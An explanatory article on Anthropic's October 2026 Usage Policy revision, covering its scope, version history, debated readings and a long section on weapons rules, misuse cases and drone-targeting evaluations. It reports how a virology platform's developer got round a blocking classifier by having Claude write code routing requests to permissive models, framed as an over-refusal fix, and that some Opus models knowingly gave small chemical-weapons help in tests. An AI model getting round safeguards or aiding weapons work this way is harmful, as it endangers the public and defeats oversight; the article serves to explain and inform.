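# Anthropic's October 2026 Usage Policy revision: weapons, surveillance, deceptive campaigns and high-risk uses

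## What the Usage Policy is and what was revised in October 2026

The Usage Policy of Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude family of AI models, sets out what people may not do with the company's products and the conditions on some permitted uses. Anthropic also still uses an older name for it, the Acceptable Use Policy. The company published the October 2026 revision on 8 October. It took effect on 12 November 2026, the date at the head of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), and replaced the version that had applied since 15 September 2025.

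Headlines were mainly about a ban on sustained cruelty toward the models, such as CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* (2026), though Anthropic reserves that rule for extreme cases. In *Claudes neue Usage Policy*, a guide for German software teams, Cornelißen (2026) called the ban the least important part of the policy for anyone building products on Claude and pointed readers instead to the sections on surveillance, high-risk uses, machines and deception.

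### Who has to follow it

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to anyone who submits inputs to the company's products, and the company calls all of these people and firms "users". It names four groups:

- people who use its own apps, such as the chatbot Claude.ai and the programming tool Claude Code
- developers and businesses that connect their software to Claude through its programming interface, or API
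- customers who get Claude through a cloud provider or an authorised reseller
- end users of other companies' products that have Claude inside

If a firm builds an appointment chatbot for clinics using Claude through Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service for AI models, the policy counts both the firm and the patients who type into the chatbot as users, even patients who have never heard of Anthropic. Cornelißen likewise notes that the rules are no looser for customers who reach Claude through Bedrock or Google Cloud. The September 2025 version, as quoted in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026), already covered anyone able to submit inputs, including through resellers or "passthrough access", so the new text mostly spells out who those people are.

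The rules are binding through contracts. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) are its contract with individual customers, and they include the Acceptable Use Policy. Resellers pass the obligation on to their own customers. For example, Carahsoft, which supplies software to American public agencies, publishes terms for Anthropic's services that require customers and their users to comply with the Usage Policy. The clinic patient in the example has presumably signed nothing with Anthropic, so in practice the company can enforce the rules against the firm that built the chatbot, by cutting off its access.

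A separate sentence in the policy covers agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser, with little supervision. Whoever builds or deploys an agent must make sure that its actions comply with the policy, including those it takes through browsers and connected systems. Cornelißen says, roughly, that they can't excuse a violation by saying the agent acted by itself.

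### Rules for people and training for the model

Anthropic's Usage Policy sets rules for people, while what Claude tends to do depends largely on training, the process that adjusts a model's internal numbers until it responds in the ways its developer wants. What the policy forbids and what Claude refuses overlap a good deal, but not completely. Someone who talks Claude into helping with a forbidden project has still broken the rules, and Claude may refuse a request that the policy permits. Deliberately working around the model's restrictions, known as jailbreaking, is itself a violation unless Anthropic has authorised it.

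In addition to the policy's rules and the model's training, Anthropic uses what it calls real-time safeguards, which are automated systems that block or limit some outputs as the model produces them. Anthropic states that a block does not by itself mean the user has violated the policy. For example, the policy expressly allows a security tester to look for weaknesses in a company's network with the company's permission, but the safeguards may still stop this work because attackers use the same techniques. Knowledge and tools that have both harmless and harmful uses are called "dual-use". Eligible customers who do dual-use work can apply for adjusted safeguards through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program and Life Sciences Verification Program.

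### The three parts

The first part, the Universal Usage Standards, sets prohibitions that apply to all users and all uses. Its 15 sections, each under a heading that begins "Do Not", cover illegal activity, critical infrastructure, break-ins to computer systems, weapons, violence and hatred, privacy, children's safety, cruel or psychologically harmful conduct, disinformation, deceptive campaigns, democratic processes, surveillance and criminal justice, fraud, abuse of Anthropic's platform, and sexually explicit content. Each heading is followed by entries introduced with "This includes", so they are examples rather than a complete list. This makes it hard to tell whether a new entry illustrates what the heading always meant or prohibits conduct that no customer had understood the heading to cover.

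Two sections end with exemptions. The section on computer systems allows authorised security work, and the section on surveillance allows, among other things, journalism, content moderation and analysis that the people concerned have agreed to.

The second part, the High-risk Use Case Requirements, covers uses that Anthropic allows with conditions. It has two branches. One is the High-risk AI Recommendation, which is model output that advises a person, or helps someone decide about a person, in one of 11 areas: law, medicine, finance, credit, insurance, housing, employment, education and credentials, access to healthcare, public benefits, and legal status and adjudication. Before the recommendation is given as advice or used in a decision, a qualified person with the authority to change it must review it. A qualified person has the training or experience to judge the output, and a licence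 where the law requires one for that work. The person being advised or decided about must also be told that AI was involved, though the user need not name Claude.

A High-risk Physical Action is an action in one of six categories that hardware takes on Claude's output without a human approving it first. One category is steering a vehicle where people may be present, and another includes adjusting a patient's drug dose. For these actions, a qualified individual must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time. Limits on things like speed, force or dose must be built into the equipment or into a controller that works independently of the model.

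Human review does not make a prohibited use permissible. For example, Claude may recommend the outcome of a civil case if a qualified person reviews the recommendation and the parties know about it, but it may not recommend a prison sentence even if a judge reviews it. Anthropic lists criminal justice decisions among the prohibited uses and expressly excludes them from the high-risk category.

The third part, the Additional Use Case Guidelines, requires chatbots and agents that deal directly with outside users to disclose that they are AI, at least at the start of each session or in the product's interface. Products that serve minors must meet further guidelines in a separate support article. This part also contains the sentence on agents and requires software in Anthropic's directories to follow the company's Software Directory Policy.

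Some general paragraphs come before the three parts. In one, Anthropic writes that its rules concern how people use its products and do not categorically exclude any industry. In another, it reserves the right to agree on different restrictions with certain government customers (the government contract exception).

### Versions since 2023

Rijo, who writes for the marketing trade site PPC Land, counts five versions in the policy's history, effective 15 September 2023, 6 June 2024, 26 June 2024, 15 September 2025 and 12 November 2026.

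The earliest, Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023), was much shorter. It had seven groups of prohibited content and a separate list of seven things that businesses could not do, including automating decisions about who gets a loan, a job or a home. Only businesses giving legal, medical or financial advice to consumers had to arrange professional review, and they also had to tell their customers that Anthropic's services helped inform the advice. Any business whose customers dealt directly with an automated service, such as a chatbot, had to disclose that the service was an AI system and not a human.

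Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) took effect on 6 June and introduced the new name and most of the present structure. Anthropic (2024) dates the update to May. The policy set out prohibitions for all users in 12 sections and expanded the rules on professional review into a list of seven high-risk categories. Lending, hiring and housing moved onto that list, so a business could now use Claude in such decisions if a qualified professional reviewed the result before it became final. It is unclear whether this relaxed the 2023 ban, since a decision that a professional has reviewed is no longer fully automated.

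Anthropic announced the next version on 15 August 2025, a month before it took effect. In Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) the company described four main changes:

- It added a section on attacks against computers, networks and infrastructure, citing the growing abilities of agents.
- It replaced broad bans on lobbying and campaign content with narrower ones on deception, disruption and the targeting of voters.
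- It rewrote the rules for law enforcement in simpler language, without changing, it said, what they allowed.
- It specified that the high-risk requirements apply to output that reaches consumers, and not to dealings between businesses.

Anthropic had already presented some of its changes as clarifications in 2025. Its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) also states that most of the new updates clarify existing rules, though not all outside readers agree. Anthropic says it revised the policy partly because Claude had taken on longer and more independent work over the past year, and users needed new examples to cover it. The other reason was new patterns of misuse in influence operations, weapons development and surveillance, which the company documented in a threat intelligence report in September 2026. Customers had five weeks between publication and the effective date.

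Rijo reports that the universal prohibitions grew from 14 sections to 15. The new text has 15. Anthropic says it added only one section, on deceptive campaigns, and assembled it from rules that had been in four other places, which is consistent with the old text having 14. The higher count is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic now forbids more, and checking whether it does requires comparing the clauses.

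### The changes by area

Outside publications quote parts of the September 2025 wording. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, reproduces the old weapons clause on its page *Anthropic Usage Policy*. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump's America* quotes the title of the old section on surveillance, which listed criminal justice first and surveillance third. Rijo quotes the old paragraphs on scope and enforcement.

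| Area | September 2025 version | October 2026 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Anyone who can submit inputs, including through resellers | Same reach, with four groups of users named |
| Weapons | Producing, modifying or designing weapons; weaponization and delivery processes | Also names software and components, such as targeting and fire control, and the arming of drones and vehicles |
| Surveillance and criminal justice | Restrictions on surveillance, tracking, profiling and biometric monitoring; limits on criminal justice uses | Names tracking through data already collected, the building of surveillance tools, and decisions or suggestions from investigation to release |
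| Deceptive campaigns | Rules spread over the sections on elections, fraud, privacy and disinformation | One section for political and commercial deception, including the seeding of sources that search engines and AI systems use |
| Elections | Included a ban on personalised vote or campaign targeting | Concentrates on deceiving voters and disrupting elections; the targeting ban is gone |
| High-risk recommendations | Seven broad categories, including automatically published media content | 11 defined areas; media content is off the list |
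| Machines | No separate controls | Human stop and independent safety limits for six categories of physical action |
| Enforcement | Anthropic may act when it learns of a violation | Anthropic may act when it suspects one; warnings join the list of responses |
| Regions | No access for unsupported regions | Clearer terms on exclusion by location or ownership |
| Conduct toward Claude | No rule | No sustained and needless abuse or cruelty |

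### Kommersant's list

The Russian business daily Kommersant published one of the earliest foreign reports on the morning after the announcement. The short item, *Anthropic запретила оскорблять нейросеть* (2026; roughly, "Anthropic has banned insulting the neural network"), leads with the cruelty rule, then says Anthropic "clarified and expanded" its list of prohibited areas. It names four of these areas without saying which were clarified and which were expanded. Each corresponds to an identifiable clause in the policy.

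The section "Do Not Undermine Democratic Processes" covers election interference, including the disruption of voting systems, vote counting and certification. The June 2024 text already had a similar entry.

The surveillance section has an entry on building or improving the surveillance capabilities of "tools, systems, or infrastructure", which corresponds to the creation of surveillance infrastructure in Kommersant's summary. The entry is narrower than the summary suggests because it covers only systems designed for the kinds of surveillance that the section prohibits. A bank may still build fraud detection for accounts whose holders have agreed to it. In June 2024, Anthropic's policy banned tracking people without their consent but had no entry on building the tools to do so.

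Developing software to control weapons corresponds to the second entry under "Do Not Develop or Design Weapons", which covers software and components for testing or operating weapons, such as those for targeting, fire control and engagement. The old clause that ConductAtlas reproduces does not mention software, although one could read its phrase about "weaponization and delivery processes" as covering some of it.

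The surveillance section's list begins with decisions in criminal proceedings. Kommersant mentions only making such decisions, but the clause also covers suggesting them. It applies to the whole course of a case, from the decision to investigate, through charges, arrest, prosecution and sentencing, to early or conditional release. The June 2024 text named only parole and sentencing as examples.

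## The main readings of the revision: clarification, expansion or relaxation

Kommersant's phrase "clarified and expanded" combines two claims. A rule that was only clarified permits the same uses as before, while an expanded prohibition permits fewer. Anthropic may also have relaxed some rules to permit more uses, a possibility Kommersant did not raise.

Almost all the public comment so far has come from journalists and trade writers. Lawyers, academics and civil-society groups seem to have published little or nothing on the revision itself. Few commentators therefore hold any one reading, and some of them apply it to only part of the policy.

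### Clarification

Anthropic is the main proponent of the clarification reading, but applies it only to "most" of the updates. On deceptive campaigns, it says specifically that its policy already prohibited networks of fake accounts and fabricated news sites. The September 2025 wording supports at least part of this claim, since it banned artificial political movements and fake personas that mislead others about where content comes from.

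The best textual support for the clarification reading is the open-ended "This includes" before each list, because it means Anthropic could add targeting software to the weapons list without banning anything new. Similarly, a landlord who changes "no pets" to "no pets, including hamsters" has not made the rule stricter, although some tenants may not have realized that it covered hamsters.

Anthropic was already using examples to explain its policy in 2025. Its help article *Using agents according to our usage policy* calls its examples "non-exhaustive illustrations" and says more will be added as agents improve. One example was monitoring people's online activities without notification or consent. The October 2026 revision includes online activities in its main entry on tracking.

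The argument from "This includes" is too broad. If the phrase makes every list open-ended, no added entry could ever count as an expansion. The argument also doesn't apply to new duties, such as fitting a machine with an independent speed limit, because a duty is not an example of a prohibited use.

Anthropic's announcements are also an incomplete guide to its changes. In August 2025 The Verge's *Anthropic has new rules for a more dangerous AI landscape* compared the old and new policies and found a change to the weapons clause that Anthropic's summary had not highlighted. The new clause, which ConductAtlas' *Provision record* reproduces, named high-yield explosives and biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. This was probably a clarification, although The Verge called it an expansion. It is hard to believe that any customer had thought nuclear weapons fell outside the earlier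 ban on weapons "designed to cause harm to or loss of human life".

### Expansion

Several news outlets reported that the revision expanded the rules. The Chinese technology site IT Home (IT之家), relaying a report by The Verge, wrote in *Anthropic修订使用政策，首次禁止用户虐待Claude AI模型* (2026) (roughly, "Anthropic revises its usage policy, banning abuse of Claude for the first time") that Anthropic had widened the weapons ban to cover software, components and the arming of drones. In *Anthropic змінює політику використання, щоб заборонити втручання у вибори* (roughly, "Anthropic changes its usage policy to ban election interference"), Syzov (2026) wrote for the Ukrainian site Internetua of "new bans" on election interference, weapons software and surveillance.

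These reports are weak evidence because neither compares the old wording with the new, and Syzov wrongly calls one of three examples "new". Anthropic had prohibited that example, election interference, since at least June 2024.

Cornelißen argues more convincingly that a customer or a firm's own legal department can now cite the explicit wording against a product team. He does not dispute Anthropic's position that the changes mostly clarify the rules and reflect what it already enforced. Suppose a firm sells software that searches employees' stored messages for signs that someone is about to resign. Under the old text, its lawyers might have argued that searching an archive was not "tracking". The new text names the analysis of previously collected data. Cornelißen advises that a feature analysing individual employees' communications needs a sound basis in consent or law, and that the model's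 provider can now point to this requirement, as can the works council and the data protection authorities.

Even a pure clarification can reduce what cautious firms build. The earlier, vague wording also gave customers some legal protection, because courts in many countries interpret an ambiguous contract term against the party that drafted it. In practice this may not have helped customers much, since Anthropic can suspend an account long before any court looks at the clause.

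The new duties are the strongest support for this reading, because they don't depend on how anyone interprets a list. Anthropic writes that it is adding controls for physical actions. Under the new text, equipment capable of High-risk Physical Actions must stop or hold a safe state when it loses its connection to Anthropic's services. A manufacturer whose robot arm continues its last command when the connection drops has to change the arm or stop using Claude to control it.

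The rules on high-risk recommendations may also have expanded, though less obviously. Cornelißen reports that Anthropic says the duties themselves have not changed. But in August 2025 the company limited them to output that reaches consumers, and it now applies them to "anyone who uses our products to make a High-risk AI Recommendation". An insurer whose underwriters use Claude to price policies without showing customers the output could have argued in 2025 that the duties did not apply, but the list now includes insurance pricing.

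### Relaxation

Rijo most clearly reads the revision as a relaxation, though only of particular rules. The September 2025 version treated automatically generated content for outside publication as a high-risk use, which required human review and disclosure of AI. The revision removed it from the high-risk list. A sports site that published Claude's match reports without human review or an AI label was therefore breaking the policy on 11 November 2026 but complying with it on this point the next day. The reports must still be accurate enough not to fall under the ban on disinformation.

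Rijo's other example is the end of the ban on personalised vote targeting. Anthropic removed the entry that banned it and also removed "Targeted Campaign Activities" from the heading above. The second change matters because the list is open-ended, so the old heading could still have covered the practice. Even so, Shanklin's (2026) article for the technology site Engadget, *Anthropic bans 'sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior'*, introduced the same revision as a tightening of election policy ahead of the American midterms, although the new rules took effect nine days after the vote.

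Other changes could also be read as relaxations. Where the law permits, users can act without human review on certain recommendations that are wholly favourable to the person concerned, such as paying an insurance claim in full. The government contract exception could loosen restrictions for some customers, although its scope is disputed.

Nobody seems to argue that the policy as a whole became looser. Rijo writes that some rules are narrower and others wider, and that for marketing and media companies the policy now has more on deception and less on specific business models.

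### Three tests

All three readings could be right about different clauses, and Anthropic's "most" leaves room for this. It makes more sense to judge the revision clause by clause, with three questions:

1. Wording: did the September 2025 version already cover the act?
2. Enforcement: had Anthropic already acted against it before October 2026?
3. Permissions: is there anyone who could do something on 11 November 2026 but not on 12 November, or the reverse?

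A reasonable standard for the wording test is what a careful customer would have understood from the old heading and its entries. This is easy to apply to "battlefield management" and "predictive policing" in the surveillance section, because Anthropic's 2023 policy already named both, though they look new to anyone who reads only the revised text. Other cases will remain arguable because the old weapons clause used general phrases that could be read broadly or narrowly.

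The enforcement test helps with those arguable cases. If Anthropic was closing accounts over an activity in the spring of 2026, it evidently thought the old text covered that activity. But a propaganda office that runs Claude through fake accounts from an unsupported country breaks several rules at once, so closing its accounts does not show which rule Anthropic relied on. Most of the known cases also involve spies, criminals and propagandists, so they are weak evidence of how the company treated a licensed defence contractor or a police software firm with a signed contract.

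The permissions test detects new duties and deleted rules, which the other two tests miss. It also doesn't depend on Anthropic's description of its own intentions, so it should usually count most when the tests disagree. But it has to consider a realistic user. If the revision takes a permission away only from people who thought "weapons" didn't include the software that aims them, the change is small.

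The tests can give different results. For example, if Anthropic banned a use for years without enforcing the ban, a customer who relied on the lack of enforcement would face a change once enforcement began, even though the rule stayed the same.

### The threat intelligence report as evidence

The main public evidence for the enforcement test is Anthropic's threat intelligence report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published on 10 September, four weeks before the new policy. It covers operations Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, while the September 2025 policy was in force. The cases fall into seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation (training another model on Claude's outputs). Anthropic was therefore acting against weapons development, surveillance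 and influence operations before it rewrote its rules on them.

Anthropic's Threat Intelligence team finds and investigates the cases. The company's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes it as a dedicated team within the Safeguards organisation, which also enforces the Usage Policy. A separate Anthropic analysis of cyber misuse draws on 832 accounts that the company identified through automated safeguards and the team's investigations, and banned between March 2025 and March 2026.

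Anthropic itself detects the misuse, decides what to do about it, chooses which cases to publish and cites them in support of its new rules. Outsiders cannot see the cases it left out or the borderline accounts it investigated and allowed to continue.

This is not a strong reason to doubt that the published cases happened. A company has little to gain from inventing a story in which Russian spies use its product, and Anthropic gives technical details that other security teams can check against their own records. It also points to some outside support from Microsoft's threat researchers, who in July 2026 described the method one of these groups used to attack guests through hotel Wi-Fi.

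Claude's contribution to each operation is less certain. Anthropic tries to judge how much AI added to the speed, scale and depth of the harm the attackers did. Nobody observed the same operations without Claude, so these judgments are informed estimates.

Anthropic's report can't show how common misuse is. The company writes that the cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. The contents list reflects this choice, with about 40 pages on influence operations and four on scams and fraud. Ordinary fraud is presumably far more common than influence operations, but there is less new to say about it.

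The report also doesn't include misuse that Anthropic failed to detect. Apart from one case of distillation, it describes no misuse of the more powerful Fable and Mythos models. This could mean that the models' safeguards work, that fewer attackers could get access to the models, or that some misuse went unnoticed.

Estimating frequency requires a sample that includes ordinary use. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports on such a sample, 250,000 conversations from a single week, and found requests that violated the company's election policies in about 0.002% of them. If that percentage is of the whole sample, it amounts to roughly five conversations, and a count that low could easily have been two or ten in another week.

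The usage shares that Anthropic reports are for Claude.ai, its consumer app. Someone running hundreds of fake accounts would more likely connect software to Claude through the API, and one such operator can produce thousands of posts. Serious influence operations could therefore exist elsewhere on the platform even if very few ordinary conversations involve violations. For weapons and surveillance, the threat intelligence report has case studies but no comparable rate.

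## Weapons: software, components and armed drones

In June 2024, Anthropic's policy had one entry on weapons, in the same section as drugs and human trafficking. The September 2025 version had four, which ConductAtlas' *Universal Prohibition on Weapons Development* reproduces from a copy captured in March 2026. The October 2026 revision has six.

| Subject | September 2025 version | October 2026 revision |
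|---|---|---|
| Weapons in general | Producing, modifying or designing weapons, explosives, dangerous materials and other systems "designed to cause harm to or loss of human life" | Adds developing and testing. "Other systems" now means those built for "lethal or destructive force", including retrofitted hardware |
| Software and components | No mention | Developing or operating them so that weapons can be tested or used, with targeting, fire control and engagement as examples |
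| Drones and delivery | "Weaponization and delivery processes" | Arming drones, vehicles and other unmanned or autonomous platforms; developing delivery systems |
| Trade | Illegal acquisition; evading controls to get weapons or precursors | Adds illegal sale and transfer; names licensing and export controls |
| Biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons | Developing them, their precursors or high-yield explosives | Every stage from design to planned use; all explosive devices; critical technology such as enrichment |
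| Biological and chemical agents | Changes that help a weapon evade detection or medical countermeasures | Changes to an agent's lethality, spread, virulence, persistence or resistance, with no mention of a weapon |

Fire control means calculating how to aim a weapon and when to fire it, and engagement means attacking the target. The policy doesn't define "weapon" or "component".

IT Home (IT之家) and Syzov presented the new wording as an expansion, but InternetUA's *Anthropic заборонила ображати Claude* (2026; roughly, "Anthropic has banned insulting Claude") said the document "clarifies" the weapons ban.

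### The misuse cases

For the enforcement test, Anthropic's threat intelligence report describes six cases that involve conventional weapons. Three were in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. Four of the six groups used Claude to write software for weapons:

- A group in northern Yemen worked on guidance software for rockets and missiles, with Claude Code doing the job of human programmers. The group test-fired one rocket, apparently without success, and within hours was asking Claude what had gone wrong.
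- A user in China, probably connected to a defence manufacturer, drafted a specification for a system that intercepts torpedoes and a proposal of more than 200 pages for the Chinese navy. The user claimed to be an American defence manufacturer.
- A small team of Russian freelancers wrote software for a swarm of attack drones that could pick targets, including people, and detonate without a human decision.
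- A military researcher in China built a tool for planning the jamming and suppression of air defences. Partway through, the researcher changed its default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan.

The other two groups did not build anything. A procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau looked for middlemen who could supply goods with both civilian and military uses, and wrote to the bureau's director that buying through them was a way around European trade controls. In China, a defence intelligence writer collected public information on microwave weapons and the firms that supply their parts.

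Anthropic says it found the four software cases through its own investigations into suspected weapons development. It gives few details about what first drew its attention, presumably because they could help other groups avoid detection. It banned every account it could link to the four groups, and in some cases passed information to other AI companies and public authorities. It also launched new classifiers, automated filters that recognise requests related to high-yield explosives and weapons development.

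The bans had limited effect on work that was already done. The Yemeni group had built a simulation toolkit that runs offline without Claude, and the Chinese air-defence researcher was running another model on an internal network. None of the six accounts describes a finished weapon in use. The groups that wrote software already had the hardware and the expertise, so Claude probably saved them time more than it gave them new abilities.

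The report's five biological cases are harder to judge because they involved working scientists, and Anthropic does not assert that any of them intended harm. In one case, virologists used a platform that resold access to Anthropic's models, and some of them wanted to alter a virus in ways that could make it more dangerous. In the others, researchers planned experiments on bird flu, drafted a grant application on poxviruses, and studied venoms and toxins. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the only reason it gives for banning the venom and toxin researchers is that they had evaded its regional restrictions.

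### Which readings survive

#### Software and components

A missile's guidance software is part of the missile, so a careful customer is unlikely to have thought that a ban on designing weapons allowed it. Under the wording test, a rule covering anything that steers, aims or fires a weapon therefore looks like a clarification.

Anthropic was already applying its weapons rule to software months before rewriting it. When it banned the user with the torpedo system, it cited the policy's ban on weapons design and development, although the text then in force did not mention software. It also cited the regional restrictions.

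The view that the revision only clarified the existing policy is weaker for software that supports a weapon without being part of it. Suppose an American firm makes test benches that record how missile parts respond to vibration. On 11 November, it could argue that it did not produce, modify or design any weapon. From 12 November, it could no longer rely on that argument, because the revision names software and components for testing weapons. None of the published cases involves a firm like this.

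The word "operate" is also new. The old general entry covered making weapons and acquiring them illegally, but not running a targeting system someone else built. Other parts of the policy probably covered some of this, since the 2024 and 2026 texts both ban facilitating violence and both list battlefield management under surveillance. So the revision expands the restrictions on suppliers of test equipment and some operators.

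The new entries refer to the "weapons functionalities of weapons systems", which implies that a weapons system also has other functions. This wording may help contractors. A company that writes software for a tank's air conditioning now has a better argument that its work is allowed than it had in 2025, but not a very strong one, because the same entry still bans developing "weapons" without that qualification.

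#### Destructive force

The policy now refers to "lethal or destructive force" instead of harm to human life, which adds systems that destroy property. Except for civilian explosives, this is mostly a clarification. The old text probably already covered a machine for wrecking unoccupied vehicles, because such a machine is a weapon in the ordinary sense of the word, though someone could have argued that it was not meant to harm anyone. Anthropic treated the torpedo interceptor as a weapon even though it also destroys machines rather than people.

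#### Drones and retrofitted hardware

Fixing a grenade to a camera drone is a clear example of "weaponization", and a way of dropping it on someone is a delivery process. Anthropic had also acted against the Russian drone team while the old text applied. Under the permissions test, no realistic user lost anything here, so the change can only be read as a clarification.

#### Trade

The June 2024 text banned marketing and distributing weapons, whether or not the sale was legal. The September 2025 version dropped those words, and the October 2026 revision bans selling and transferring weapons only where doing so is illegal. A licensed gun shop that used Claude to write its catalogue would have broken the rules in 2024 but not since September 2025, so the relaxation came a year before the revision. The 2026 additions change little, since Anthropic bans illegal activity in a separate section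 and had a similar entry in 2024.

The Moscow procurement case fits neither version well, because the goods included magnetometers and oxygen equipment for aircrew, which are not weapons. The new entry on evading controls also drops "precursors", which still appear in the entry on biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. The ban on breaking the law seems a better basis for closing that account than the weapons section.

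#### Biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons

Most of the new verbs in this entry are clarifications. The old text mentioned only developing a nerve agent, but any reasonable reader would have understood that Claude wasn't allowed to help plan the use of one either. The reference to enrichment is less clearly a clarification, because power stations need enriched uranium too. A company that designs equipment for civilian fuel now has to rely on the words "weapons-critical" and the section's heading to show that the ban doesn't cover its work.

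The last entry is the strongest candidate for an expansion. The old wording covered weapons and their precursors, including modifications to them. The new entry bans modifying, designing or testing biological and chemical agents to "adjust or optimize" how dangerous they are, whatever the reason. Read literally, that includes weakening a virus to make a vaccine, because weakening it adjusts its virulence.

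The heading is "Do Not Develop or Design Weapons", so the entry probably means work directed at a weapon. On that reading, though, it adds little to the entry before it. The weapons section has no exemption for medical research like the one for authorised security work. But Anthropic runs its Life Sciences Verification Program, and there would be little point in adjusting safeguards for research that the policy forbids in every case. The company most likely intends to allow such work by researchers it has checked, although the text doesn't say so.

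The enforcement test weakly supports expansion here. Anthropic banned the toxin researchers for evading regional restrictions, and its report describes their work as dual-use research rather than weapons development. If Anthropic had thought the old weapons clause plainly covered them, it could have cited that clause too.

### Borderline cases

Anthropic says its rules concern uses and do not categorically exclude any industry, which matters most to companies that make weapons. A missile manufacturer can use Claude for payroll and tax returns, but its engineers can't use it to work on the missile. The statement applies only where a use complies with the rest of the policy, so it does not exempt these companies from any rule.

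Some office work at the same company would be riskier. The Chinese torpedo project was mostly documents, including a specification and a sales proposal, and Anthropic still counted it as weapons work. It would therefore probably object to a manufacturer having Claude draft a technical bid for a new missile, unless the manufacturer has a government contract with different terms.

The weapons section does not cover a start-up that uses Claude to write the autopilot for its crop-survey drones, because the drones carry no weapon, though the separate rules on machines may apply. The start-up's work could still trigger the new classifiers, since the code that keeps a drone on course is much the same whatever the drone is for. The Yemeni group itself adapted an open-source autopilot. The start-up would violate the weapons section if it used Claude to add a release mechanism for a customer who wanted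 to drop explosives.

Counter-drone defence is more difficult because the policy has no exception for defensive weapons. An interceptor that rams or shoots down a drone delivers destructive force, and the torpedo case suggests that Anthropic would have banned work on it under the old text too. A radar that only warns an airport of an approaching drone is probably allowed because it destroys nothing. If the same radar passes the drone's position to a gun, it looks more like a targeting component. Jammers fall between interceptors and warning radars because they usually cut a drone's connection without damaging it.

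The new wording may fit its apparent purpose worst in the case of commercial blasting. Under the 2025 text, a quarry could say that its explosives were not "designed to cause harm to or loss of human life", but the new standard covers anything meant to be destructive, which they are. Another new entry bans planning the deployment of explosive devices, which is a blasting engineer's job. The heading still limits the section to weapons, and Anthropic is unlikely to have meant to ban quarrying. Even so, a cautious quarry would ask Anthropic before using Claude to design a blast, though it would run little risk using Claude for licence applications or safety training.

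Nothing in the section covers video games or board games about war, which are fiction. Professional war games in which officers discuss what each side might do also seem to be allowed. The difficulty begins when a simulation is accurate enough that somebody could use its results to plan an attack on a real target. The Chinese air-defence tool was in one sense a simulation, but it ranked actual sites in Taiwan and worked out how to attack them.

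### How much current models help

Anthropic says its tests showed that two of its 2025 models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a skilled person with dangerous biological research. It says it can no longer give that assurance for its current models.

The most detailed evidence on conventional weapons comes from Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), which its Frontier Red Team published on the same day as the threat intelligence report. The team gave models a written brief and a simulated drone with a fixed number of test flights. Each model wrote flight software, saw how the drone performed, revised its code and tried again, without human help or internet access.

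One task was to steer the drone into a vehicle that had been marked for the model at the start. The team tested nine settings, with five trials of 12 flights in each, or 540 flights per model. Another task was to drop a dummy payload within five metres of a target, roughly the lethal radius of a grenade. The team tested four Claude models and Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weights model, which anyone can download and run.

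| Task | Opus 5 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 | Kimi K3 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit a parked, easily visible vehicle | 80% | 70% | 53% | 15% | 5% |
| Hit a vehicle moving at road speed | 47% | 20% | 17% | 1.6% | 0% |
| Hit the vehicle, all nine settings | 20% | 13% | 10% | 1.6% | 0.7% |
| Drop within 5 m of a slowly moving target | 76% | 77% | 69% | 53% | Missed most |
| The same with a weaving target and gusts of wind | 28% | 4% | 7% | Almost none | Almost none |

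Results were similar on a third task, flying to a destination with unreliable satellite navigation. Every model except Sonnet 5 succeeded when the signal was good. When the signal dropped out near the end, Opus 5 arrived within five metres on about a third of its flights, and no model succeeded in the hardest setting.

Small differences between the models, such as 80% versus 70%, could easily be due to chance, though the gap between 80% and 5% is very unlikely to be. Each of the first two rows is based on 60 flights from only five trials, and flights in the same trial share much of their code. Performance falls quickly as the task becomes more realistic, and no model could reliably hit a vehicle that was camouflaged, evading the drone or surrounded by decoys.

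The results could overstate or understate the danger. The simulated pictures were much simpler than real ones, and nobody tested the software on an actual drone. But a real weapons team would have engineers, the internet and better cameras. Anthropic thinks its results are more likely to understate the danger, which seems reasonable for a team with some expertise and less so for an amateur who has never built a drone. The tests also had no comparison group of people working without AI, so they can't show how much a model helps.

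Opus 5 was the best model overall on these tasks, ahead of the Mythos models. Anthropic does not offer Mythos 5 to the general public, but the accounts in its weapons cases used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, so restricting the Mythos models does not keep this skill away from ordinary accounts. Kimi K3 was well behind on the harder tasks but still landed about half its drops near a moving target, and Anthropic's usage policies do not apply to someone running it on their own computer.

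A model that is able to help with weapons might still refuse. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reported in February that Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 had sometimes knowingly given small amounts of help toward chemical weapons in tests where they operated a computer. Anthropic called the overall risk in that assessment low but not negligible. In the Yemeni case, Anthropic's safeguards blocked many requests, but not all.

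### Detecting intent

Much of the weapons section depends on the purpose of the work, which Anthropic usually has to infer from the messages it receives. The groups in the threat intelligence report made this difficult by spreading their work over many sessions, so that no single conversation revealed the project. Anthropic says the Moscow manager's requests for quotes and supplier searches each looked ordinary on their own. The Russian drone team had nine accounts and used eight only for normal freelance work.

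In the virology case, Anthropic's classifier blocked the requests about altering the virus. The platform's developer then built a system that sent such requests to more permissive models from other companies. Claude wrote much of the code because the developer had described the system as a fix for a model that refused too often. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator returned within days.

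Some of the new wording makes the problem easier by naming functions. A reviewer can often recognise fire-control code without knowing the writer's motives, whereas reviewers may disagree about whether something was "designed to cause harm". Naming functions works less well for navigation or image recognition, which harmless drones also need. Anthropic admits that its weapons classifiers will be imperfect for this reason, but says that starting with an imperfect filter and improving it is better than having none.

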